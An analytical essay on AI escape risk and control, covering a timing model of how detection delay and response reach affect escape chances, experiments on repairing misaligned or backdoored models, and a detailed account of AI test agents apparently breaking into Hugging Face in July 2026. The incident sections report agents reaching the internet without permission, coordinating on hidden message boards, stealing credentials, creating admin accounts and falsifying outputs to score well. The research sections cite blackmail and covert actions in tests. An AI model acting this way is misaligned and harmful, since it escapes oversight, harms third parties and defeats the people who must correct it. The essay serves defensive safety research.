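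In one set of simulations, blocking each infected machine by its address worked only if the defenders reacted within 20 minutes. In another, they filtered out all traffic that carried the worm's recognisable content, and they could take up to two hours. They had longer with the filter because they could use what they learned from the first infection to block every later one, whereas they had to add each infected machine to the address list separately. The equivalent choice for an AI company is between switching off the copy it has caught and stopping every copy of that AI. The company can afford to respond more slowly if it acts on what the escape attempts have in common.

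These first simulations assumed that every machine on the internet took part in the defence. Moore and colleagues then used a map of the real network, with filters at only the 100 best-connected internet providers. The filters covered 99.7% of the paths between the networks that held vulnerable machines. Even when it reacted in less than a second, this defence could not keep infections below 18% against a worm ten times as aggressive as Code-Red, because the worm kept spreading through the unfiltered 0.3% of paths.

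A gap that small would barely matter in the timing model, where it adds about a quarter of a percentage point to the chance of escape. It matters more for worms because each newly infected machine starts attacking others, while a route in the timing model never opens new ones. The worm result also comes from an old simulation of much simpler programs. It applies to an AI to the extent that the AI could use one overlooked route to start others, for example by launching more copies of itself. A company facing that possibility would need a reach much closer to 100%.

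### What the timing model leaves out

The timing model treats the routes as identical. If they differ and the response is instant, the chance of escape is the sum of the success rates divided by the sum of the success and detection rates. Suppose the company can't see one of the ten routes at all, and that route is ten times as likely as the others to succeed on any given day. The chance of escape rises from 10% to 19%. If the company instead detects activity on one route ten times as fast as on the others, the chance falls to about 5.5%, because a detection there closes the other nine. An AI that has some idea of where the company is looking would tend to raise the chance of escape by favouring the routes with the least monitoring.

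Constant rates are another simplification. They imply that a route could succeed in its first minute, but a real attempt usually needs some work before it can succeed. Suppose all ten routes begin together and need exactly ten days, and the company has a 90% chance of detecting each one before it is complete. If the response is instant, the AI escapes only if the company detects none of the ten, which has a chance of 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If the response takes more than ten days, the chance of escape is back at 65%. For routes of fixed length, the timing model therefore greatly understates the value of responding before the work is finished, and it may overstate the value of responding just after.

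The model also leaves out false alarms. Adding them would directly lower the risk a little, because a company that stops its AI over a false alarm also stops any escape attempt it hasn't noticed. One false alarm every ten days, even if each closed every route for good, would lower the chance of escape only from 10% to about 9%. But false alarms probably also have a larger, indirect effect that raises the risk. If frequent false alarms made the staff take a day to handle a warning that they would otherwise have handled in an hour, the chance of escape would rise from 10% to 17%. If they made the staff switch the alarm off, there would be no shared response at all.

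The timing model's most serious omission is that the company may never understand some of its detections. The model counts the time needed to understand a detection as part of the response delay, which assumes that understanding eventually comes. It never comes if a safeguard blocks an attempt and nobody looks into it. Suppose the company responds instantly and completely to every detection it recognises as an escape attempt. If it recognises half of them, the chance of escape is 18%. If it recognises one in ten, the chance is 46%, even though its safeguards stop just as many individual attempts. This omission always makes the timing model too optimistic.

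By contrast, shared weaknesses, such as several routes that depend on one administrator's account, make the true risk lower than the formula gives.

### Measuring delay and reach

A company can't observe the success rate of real escape attempts, and wouldn't want enough attempts to estimate it. But it can measure most of the other quantities in safe exercises where a team plays the AI.

The response delay has to be measured from the first visible sign of the attempt, even if people only recognise that sign later in the logs. A company that starts measuring when an investigator confirms the attempt leaves out the recognition delay, which could be most of the total. The measurement should end when somebody has checked that the other routes are closed, since an order to close them may take hours to carry out or may not work.

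A single average is a poor summary of the delay. Suppose a company responds within an hour nine times out of ten and takes thirty days the tenth time. Using its median delay of an hour would give a 10% chance of escape, and using its mean delay of about three days would give 29%. The correct figure is about 16%, and almost all of the excess over 10% comes from the rare slow response. The company needs to know the whole range of delays, and especially what went wrong in the slowest cases. For a similar reason, Moore and colleagues judged defences by the outcome that 95% of simulated outbreaks stayed within. They warned that a system designed for the average outbreak would fail regularly.

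To measure reach, the exercise team can set up harmless stand-ins for escape routes without telling the responders how many there are or where they are. After the response, the team counts how many still work. If the responders listed the routes themselves, the measured reach would be too high, because the list would leave out routes they hadn't thought of.

The outcome depends on the share of routes the response covers, which can be very different from the share of departments or organisations that take part. In the worm simulations, filters at the ten best-connected providers, out of more than 11,000 networks in the routing table, covered almost 90% of the paths between vulnerable machines, while filters at three-quarters of all customer networks covered about 75%. An AI company might likewise cover more routes by warning one cloud provider that can shut down thousands of machines than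 by warning a hundred firms that host none of them.

The exercises should also record how many blocked attempts led someone to ask whether there were other attempts, because defenses can block most attempts even when people recognize few of them.

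## Experiments on repairing a model after bad behaviour is found

Retraining a model caught trying to escape may close all its escape routes or only the one its developer knows about. No published experiment seems to have measured this directly, but researchers have measured whether a fix built from a few examples of bad behaviour also stops bad behaviour that the examples didn't contain.

### One example of each attack

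Some of the best results come from changing the detector and leaving the model unchanged. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful answers it would normally refuse. They took six known types of jailbreak, gave the defence one successful example of each, and measured how many new attacks succeeded.

Their best defence used proliferation, the step Redwood Research had proposed earlier that year. A language model made 1,000 attempts to imitate each type of jailbreak, and the researchers then fine-tuned a filter on these imitations and harmless queries. (Fine-tuning means training a model further on a comparatively small set of examples.) Averaged over three models, the filter cut the success rate of new attacks by 99.6%, and that of variants unlike anything in its training by 93.6%. It refused hardly any more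 harmless queries than before.

Much of the filter's success came from the imitations. When the researchers trained it only on the observed examples, repeated many times, about 12% of attacks still got through, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full set of imitations. A simpler defence, which blocked prompts that matched certain text patterns, was also very good at stopping familiar attacks after one example of each type, but it did much worse on the variants, which is the overfitting Redwood Research warned about.

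But every variant belonged to one of the six types, so the filter had seen an example of each type it faced. A company that has caught only the attempt on the storage system is in a worse position, because an attempt on the data centre would be like a seventh type, one its filter has no example of. The experiment also assumes that someone can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, so it leaves out the recognition delay. Peng and colleagues think rapid response may be inadequate on its own when a single failure can do great harm, as an escape could.

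### Misbehaviour with a shared cause

Retraining a model against one kind of misbehaviour can also reduce other kinds when they have the same cause inside the model. The best-studied example of such a shared cause is *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to code, for instance by praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice.

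Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that this damage was easy to reverse. They fine-tuned the misaligned model on secure code and, in a separate run, on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original training. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of answers were misaligned in the secure code run and 0.5% in the health advice run. (The paper gives the size of the repair as 120 examples in one place and 200 in another, but 35 steps of four make 140.) Rates of every misbehaviour in a wider set also fell, although some hadn't returned to normal after 180 steps.

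The same researchers looked for an explanation in the model's internal activity and found a pattern they named the "toxic persona". It is normally most active when the model processes the words of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in the damaged versions. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, obtained similar results with four other models, where adjusting a single feature reduced misalignment almost to its normal rate.

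The persona is a common cause of the bad medical advice and the praise for Nazis, so a repair that weakens it affects both. Insecure code is a partial exception, because the model that Wang and colleagues repaired with health advice was more likely to keep writing it than the one they repaired with secure code. The health advice mainly stopped the misbehaviour that had spread, and did less to fix the original fault.

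*Safety at One Shot* (2026) found that a single safety example could restore the alignment of models corrupted by harmful fine-tuning, without making them less useful. However, the researchers selected that example carefully, and a company can't choose which escape attempt it catches.

These repairs may have been easy because the damage was recent. The models behaved well before a short period of bad training, so the repair only had to restore what they had already learned. Wang and colleagues warn that their result covers only this type of misalignment. A model that became a schemer during its main training may have no earlier good behaviour to restore.

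### What standard tests missed

A repaired model can also do well on standard tests but still sometimes misbehave when a prompt resembles its bad training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation, far more than Wang and colleagues had used. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers added an instruction to format the answer as code, which made the prompts resemble the bad training, 0.41% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from a GPT-4o that had never had the bad training.

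That is only about one answer in 240, and most of the eight questions produced no substantial misalignment. But a company that runs hundreds of copies of a model as programmers would give it many chances to misbehave every day. The repair had also worked least well on coding prompts, which are the kind those copies would receive.

The effect was much larger when the researchers mixed good and bad examples in a single round of training. With 20% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% of those with the coding instruction. The good examples didn't come after the bad ones, so this wasn't a repair, but it is closer to how a real model might go wrong, because a developer's training data would mix any bad examples with a great many good ones.

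*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that bad training affected a prompt less the further the prompt lay from the bad examples in the model's internal representation. If good training weakens with distance in the same way, a repair based on the storage attempt might have little effect on the model's behaviour at the data centre. The original misbehaviour could also survive in the setting that produced it, which may not be where the company caught the model. The company would therefore have to test the model both at the data centre and in that original setting.

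### Repairing one failure at a time

The broadest evidence for successful repair comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents searched for the repairs. The researchers chose ten failures that existing tests can measure, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each failure, five agents based on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model, which they could train for about 30 minutes at a time on one chip. The agents kept improving the methods that scored best across three to five tests, and the researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

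The researchers then ran a test the agents had never seen. For all ten failures, the model repaired with the leading method scored better than the unrepaired model. The repairs also did better in almost all of a series of longer simulated conversations, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score for deception and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. That comparison favours the agents, because they could try many methods and keep the best, whereas the humans submitted an idea without being able to test and revise it.

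Each unseen test measured the same failure as the tests used in the repair. The experiment therefore shows that a repair can carry over to an unseen test of the same failure, but not that a repair for deception also reduces power seeking. Chen and colleagues point out that fixing one failure can make another worse.

The side experiment most relevant to a company that has caught only one escape attempt gave the agents a single test to improve on. The resulting repair did not generalise. Three to five tests with different sources and framings gave the agents evidence of what the failure had in common across situations. A company could try to get the same variety by proliferating its one attempt into many variations, but variations on the storage attempt would all still begin at the storage system.

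The company would also need a test for the failure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents can't work on a failure that is too new or too rare to have one. They suggest building a tool that turns a few records of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. The company would need that tool before it could repair a model that had attempted to escape.

### Training on examples and training on reasons

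The content of the training examples may matter as much as their number. In one Anthropic test, the model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs of this test, and that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so.

A perfect score can be misleading. When Anthropic trained a model to behave well in dilemmas like those in the test, it misbehaved less on the test but did no better in separate automated audits. The company considers such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it. Training a model against a detector can also teach it to hide bad behaviour.

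Less direct training worked better. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably, improved the model's behaviour in situations very different from the training material. In another experiment, Anthropic trained a model first on material about its intended character and values, then on simple conversations with one question and one answer. The model then behaved better as an email agent, although none of those conversations resembled that job.

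In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI researchers trained models on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. The choice of documents affected behaviour in situations similar to the training material, but the effect shrank as the situations became less similar. On tests where the model worked as an agent, neither set of documents made a detectable difference. The training was meant to prevent bad behaviour, not repair it. But a model would also be working as an agent during an escape, so a repair's success in conversation is weak evidence that it would prevent one.

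### Training against scheming

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming, describes the experiment closest to scheming. They trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about a written set of rules against covert actions before it acted. In tests across 26 kinds of situation that differed from the training, its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. This is strong evidence that a repair can extend to situations the model wasn't trained on.

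But the trained model also became more likely to mention in its reasoning that it might be in a test. The researchers showed that this awareness reduces covert actions, so part of the improvement may disappear when a model believes its situation is real. Even when Anthropic picked the main cases in its own audits from records in which the model never mentioned a test, it could not confidently rule out that the model had recognised one.

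*Sleeper Agents*, published by Hubinger and colleagues in January 2024, showed that safety training can leave bad behaviour in place. They built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The models still inserted the flaws after several standard kinds of safety training. Because the researchers planted this behaviour on purpose, the experiment doesn't show how often a model would develop it by itself.

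### Whether a repair lasts

In the timing model, a closed route stays closed. In practice, companies keep training their models after repairing them, and this can undo the repair. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the bad behaviour comes back.

The researchers first trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following planted hints towards wrong answers. It switched to the planted answer on 70.3% of the questions it could answer correctly without a hint. They then tried to repair it with 1,000 questions that contained the same kinds of hint. Some methods trained it to imitate good answers, while others rewarded it for answering correctly. Finally, they trained the repaired model on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to cheating.

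| Repair method | Cheating after repair | After unrelated training | After 2,000 new examples of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating good answers | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Rewarding correct answers | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| Rewarding recovery from half-finished cheating | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

The last column comes from a separate test in which the researchers deliberately retrained the repaired model to cheat. The effect of the unrelated training is more worrying for a developer, because it roughly doubled the cheating without anyone intending it. A company that tested its model only on the day of the repair would miss this increase.

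The most durable method, which He and colleagues developed, starts the model partway through a recorded bad answer and rewards it for getting back to a good one. A company that had caught an escape attempt would have some recorded bad behaviour to use, but the researchers could produce as many bad answers as they needed.

The researchers' method did even better on a model with emergent misalignment. Before the repair, that model gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time. The repair used about 500 general safety examples because there was no particular hint to target. Training the model to imitate good answers reduced the rate to 3.8%, but 18,000 further examples of insecure code raised it back up to 14.8%. With the researchers' method, the rate stayed below 2%. Unrelated training made little difference here.

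Results also depended on the model. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, simple imitation withstood 2,000 new examples of cheating better than the researchers' method did. Rewarding correct answers without any preparation failed on that model, which still followed the planted hints about 75% of the time, and its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 47% to 25%. A repair that works on one model may therefore fail on another or even make it worse.

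### How many examples and how many hours

Shlegeris's guess that a company would need 10 to 1,000 caught attempts looks reasonable given these experiments, but they don't really test it, because most of the examples were not caught misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues used ordinary correct answers, and Peng and colleagues turned one observed attack of each type into hundreds of imitations. A company is probably limited by the variety of the attempts it has caught, since it can generate thousands of further examples.

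The time a repair takes is easier to estimate. In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, each training run took about half an hour, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to find a method that beat the best human idea. The researchers also tried a much more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data on it over about 60 hours. The best set, of about 2,400 examples, raised the model's score on an audit of all ten failures to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. The agent had been trying to raise that same score, so the 65% is not an independent result.

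In the timing model, these delays would raise the risk of escape if the caught AI kept running during the repair. Suppose the AI is pursuing ten routes and the repair eventually closes all of them. Its chance of escape is 10% if the repair takes half an hour, 12% if it takes 6.4 hours, and 26% if it takes 60 hours. Pausing the AI before repairing it would avoid this added risk.

Using AI agents to speed up repairs creates another problem, because a company that has just caught its best model scheming can't trust copies of that model to repair it. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods their agents produced, mostly resubmitting the same method in the hope of a lucky score. None of the 39 was among the repairs they reported, but they note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

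### An experiment that would measure reach

The models in these experiments either had training that made them misbehave or misbehaved in tests. None was running a coordinated plan in which several copies worked towards the same end by different routes. A direct measurement of a repair's reach would need such a plan. It could use the same kind of stand-in routes as the exercises described earlier, in a simulated company cut off from the outside world:

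1. Researchers train a model to pursue one hidden goal, and give its copies ten different ways to achieve it.
2. They record how often the copies attempt each route and how often they succeed.
3. A separate team receives the record of one caught attempt. It repairs the model without knowing about the other routes.
4. The researchers put the repaired model back to work and measure the other nine routes again.

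If the repair closed seven of the nine routes, its reach would be 78%. In the timing model, even an instant repair with that reach would leave a 26% chance of escape, about the same as a perfect repair that took 60 hours. The researchers should repeat the experiment with each route as the one caught, since the repair team may learn far more from some attempts than from others. They should also give a comparison model the same amount of ordinary good training without the caught attempt, to measure how much the catch itself contributed.

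Researchers could address the weaknesses of the earlier experiments by testing the nine routes again after weeks of unrelated training, and by comparing runs in which the model mentions that it may be in a test with runs in which it doesn't. The model may still suspect a test without mentioning it.

The experiments should also let the repaired copies find the notes and half-finished work that earlier copies left behind, because a model that would no longer start an escape attempt might still continue one.

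## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of the hosting company Hugging Face. Most of the agents were copies of one model. Hundreds of them worked together and tried several approaches at once, which no model in the repair experiments had done. Two companies had to notice them, understand what they were doing and stop them.

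The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI's technical report describes what the company detected and how it responded. Hugging Face, the victim, gave its first account in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and published a longer one on 27 July. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour with two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

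### The sequence of events

All times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission. At about the same time, an internal OpenAI team notices some of this. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to agents taking ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders discover a break-in to an internal service. They take the service offline and rebuild it. |
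| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again (00:06). |
| 9 July | The first action that Hugging Face later recovers takes place (02:28). |
| 11 July | Agents first extract data from Hugging Face's production systems (04:38). |
| 12 July | Many of the agents stop at the same moment, for an unknown reason (about 01:30). |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts the agents' access. The last recovered action follows (14:14). |
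| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity (12:03). Responders begin stopping the tests (17:37). |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and informs Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible. |

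The times for 9 and 13 July come from Hugging Face's longer report. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) summarises that report, and skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the same times from it. Hugging Face reconstructed the actions from the agents' logs on an outside system, so 9 July is only the date of the earliest activity it could recover. OpenAI's records show agents back on the internet about 26 hours earlier. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), based on a conference talk by OpenAI, dates OpenAI's first enquiry to 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI's own report does.

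OpenAI discovered its responsibility partly by luck. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials while dealing with its own break-in, so the companies realised they might be investigating the same incident. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. If they already had that name on 17 July, when OpenAI first got in touch, the companies could have made the connection three days sooner by comparing technical details. Hugging Face's public disclosure had reached OpenAI, but OpenAI at first thought it might itself be a victim. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported OpenAI's public admission, which came five days after that disclosure.

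### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble three times before the agents reached Hugging Face. The first time was around 26 May, 46 days before the break-in, when an internal team found an agent using an unapproved message board and agents accessing the internet against the rules. OpenAI's report mentions no action in response.

On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, the alert worked, and responders correctly traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym run. The agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped, and the company decided to let the agents continue even though it broadly understood what they were doing.

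The third warning came late on 4 July, when the agents' traffic overloaded the same service and made it unavailable. The next day, responders found signs that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and reported the flaw to its maker. Greenblatt and the METR investigators add that the rebuild erased the agents' messages. The company resumed its tests on 7 July.

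OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### Why closing one path did not close the next

In early July OpenAI treated the break-in as a software fault. By that standard the repair succeeded, since three attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July. But agents found another way out at 00:06 on 8 July, about three hours after the first runs in the investigators' data began, and by that afternoon they also had a new message board.

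The model mainly responsible for the break-in had been in training during the weeks when agents could use the first message board and reach the internet. OpenAI's later review found that training had sometimes rewarded this kind of behaviour. Repairing the service and erasing the messages could not remove what the model had already learned.

If OpenAI had treated the event as a catch, it would have asked what else the same model might try. It had good evidence that the acts were deliberate. Somebody had broken into the service and created an unauthorised account, and the responders knew that agents had been misusing the service. Pausing the model during the investigation would have closed its later escape routes too, including those that relied on flaws OpenAI didn't know about. Instead, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not see the significance of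 the agents' messages to one another.

Hugging Face had the same problem over a few days. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* describes the intruder changing routes and rebuilding its access whenever defenders closed one path. Forlini's (2026) *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that AI agents let an attacker replace failed paths much faster. The break-in ended only after Hugging Face cut off the agents' network access.

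### How long recognition and response took

The recognition delay ends on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in. The end of the response delay is harder to date because OpenAI acted in stages. It blocked the test and cut its research agents off from the outside network on 20 July, stopped all use of the model mainly responsible on 25 July, and shut down another version from the same family on 29 July.

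| Start of the count | Recognition delay, to 20 July | Response delay, to 25 July | Response delay, to 29 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sign that staff noticed, 26 May | 55 days | 60 days | 64 days |
| First recovered action, 9 July | 11 days | 16 days | 20 days |
| Monitoring alert, 19 July | 1 day | 6 days | 10 days |

Recognition took up more than half of the response delay if the delay is counted from either of the first two dates. OpenAI's responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July. Counting from that alert makes OpenAI look fast because it leaves out the previous 54 days, which began when its staff first noticed something wrong.

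In the five and a half hours between the alert and when responders began stopping the tests, agents took control of a machine in OpenAI's research environment, created an administrator account and read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which would be useful to an AI that wanted to stop its developer from responding.

At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on one part of the system to having administrator access across several parts in under 13 hours, much faster than the ten-day routes in the timing model. Hugging Face's response took about 58 hours, from the first extraction of data to the last recovered action.

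According to noze, several layers of Hugging Face's security also produced signals during the attack, but the company failed to connect them or give them a high enough priority. The agents got in on a Saturday. Afterwards, the company made sure that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial AI models, but they refused to analyse it because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then switched to an open model on its own computers. It says this let it work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would usually take days. It advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident.

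OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The METR–Redwood investigation did not examine that claim. An earlier alert might not have been enough, because nobody stopped the run in response to the 27 June alert. A new rule may matter more. OpenAI now expects teams that receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, staff who wanted the run to continue on 27 June would have had to show that the alert was false.

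### Many agents, one model

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. Greenblatt and the METR investigators found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells.

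More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack joined in. This fits Shlegeris's view that copies of one AI tend to behave alike. However, the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong describes an agent that judged the activity malicious and declined to take part.

The agents' circumstances also mattered. The agents on the board were a small minority of those OpenAI had launched, and most had tasks they could not solve. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A company therefore can't assume that every copy of a caught model is already taking part in the attempt, but it has reason to expect that other copies would join if they were in the same position.

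Stopping individual agents would have achieved little. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to another agent with a larger budget, which then directed much of the work. Some agents near the end of their budgets risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same time, including all eleven that the investigators' analysis had identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. Activity fell sharply afterwards. The investigators think an outside process ended these agents' runs unexpectedly, but they don't know what it was, and neither company is known to have begun its response by then. The event showed how quickly many agents can be stopped together when they run on the same company's computers.

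The attack continued after the sudden stop. According to noze's daily figures, about 28% of the recovered actions took place on 12 and 13 July, and almost all of that period came after the stop. The remaining agents copied Hugging Face's source code and regained administrator control of the service that OpenAI had rebuilt a week earlier. They could still use the files and instructions on the board. In the timing model's terms, the stop was immediate but its reach was incomplete.

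On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents and had another company shut them out of a system they were using as a base. This affected all the agents at once, whatever each was working on. One agent assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover.

But Hugging Face could close only the routes into its own systems. It didn't know whose agents they were, so the routes inside OpenAI stayed open for more than six days afterwards. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping only the model responsible on 13 July would not have prevented this, because another model could continue its unfinished work.

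### What OpenAI did with the models

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by the agents and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. The company rebuilt the systems the agents had compromised. By 23 July its staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack and locked away the weights. Two days later OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible and of models derived from it.

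Forlini reports that on 28 July OpenAI described the model as deactivated, encrypted and closed to researchers. The next day, staff shut down another, little-used version from the same family. A company can stop only the copies it knows about, and OpenAI needed more than a week to find this one.

Locking the model away also limited the investigation. Redwood Research recommends rerunning a model in the same situations after catching it, but Greenblatt and his colleagues had to work from records. They had no access to the research model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers had none either.

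GPT-5.6 Sol remained publicly available, and OpenAI's report gives two reasons why it posed less risk to customers than the test might suggest. The commercial version has safeguards that were switched off for the test, and in OpenAI's experiments the usual instructions and software reduced the tendency to attack outside systems by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI's response was much narrower than the broad stop that Shlegeris proposes for a company that has found a scheming model, but nobody had shown that either model was scheming.

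### Why this was not a test of a scheming model

None of the accounts describes a plan to escape human control. The agents wanted a better test score. They believed that an automated scorer would check whether they had obtained their answers in the intended way, but OpenAI had not included that check. The customer content they accessed supports this motive. It consisted only of five datasets apparently connected with such tests, according to *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). They also took source code and credentials from Hugging Face itself. By 19 July they had taken over some of the computers they ran on, which is close to an escape in its effects, although OpenAI regained control.

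The investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July. It did not examine how OpenAI detected the incident, how it responded, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The reported response times therefore come from OpenAI itself. One reader on LessWrong criticised OpenAI for setting very restrictive terms and called for the kind of access and editorial independence that US transport accident investigators have.

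The records also have weaknesses. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents were based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They made mistakes, and the investigators could not rule out that they had been deliberately misleading. The agents under investigation had falsified outputs in at least 96 transcripts, apparently in small trials of the technique. But OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

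One of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot that might be the last, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The agents gave OpenAI plenty of warning by overloading a service, writing tens of thousands of messages where OpenAI could have read them, and trying again within hours when the tests resumed. This tested how fast the defenders could understand and respond to signs that were already there. A scheming model that noticed the repair of 5 July could instead have behaved well for months before trying again.

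## What other developers found and did after July 2026

OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which gave other developers good reason to check whether their own models had done something similar. Within nine days, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins, and Meta and Google disclosed others later. OpenAI spent months reviewing its records and by late October had informed more than 100 organisations about incidents. It also paused some training twice, the second time after another of its agents got onto the internet.

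### Break-ins at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic also reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs and announced on 30 July that its models had hacked into three other organisations. In each case the model hacked a real organisation during an exercise with a fictional scenario, in which it had to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of text.

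According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI's report prompted Anthropic's review. This is the clearest case of one developer's catch changing what another did. A smaller review might have missed all three incidents. If each took place in a single run, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of including any of them.

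Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had reached the internet and hacked another company during a cybersecurity test run by Irregular, a start-up that tests models for AI developers. Irregular's spokesperson said the cause was the same problem with the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. On 18 September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, also in tests run by Irregular. OpenAI has also disclosed an incident in one of Irregular's tests and another in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had intentionally given the agents internet access.

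Redwood Research's argument depends on the same model being behind the later attempts. That isn't true across companies, since stopping Claude has no effect on Gemini. However, several of these incidents shared a testing contractor, Irregular. A warning to Irregular could protect several developers at once if it changed every customer's tests, not only those of the customer that complained. The shared contractor also makes the incidents weaker evidence about AI models in general, because a single fault in a test environment can produce break-ins at several companies.

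Google confirmed the break-ins 59 days after OpenAI's admission, and only after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked about them. Google may have found them early and kept quiet, or it may have found them late. If it kept quiet, it could still have fixed the fault in its own systems, but other developers couldn't have responded to a catch they hadn't heard about.

### OpenAI's search through its own records

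On 18 June, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics without authorisation while looking for information about public spending on medicines. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August while reviewing its models' activity and told the Australian government on 10 September, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the incident on 24 September and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. His government said the agent had not accessed any personal information.

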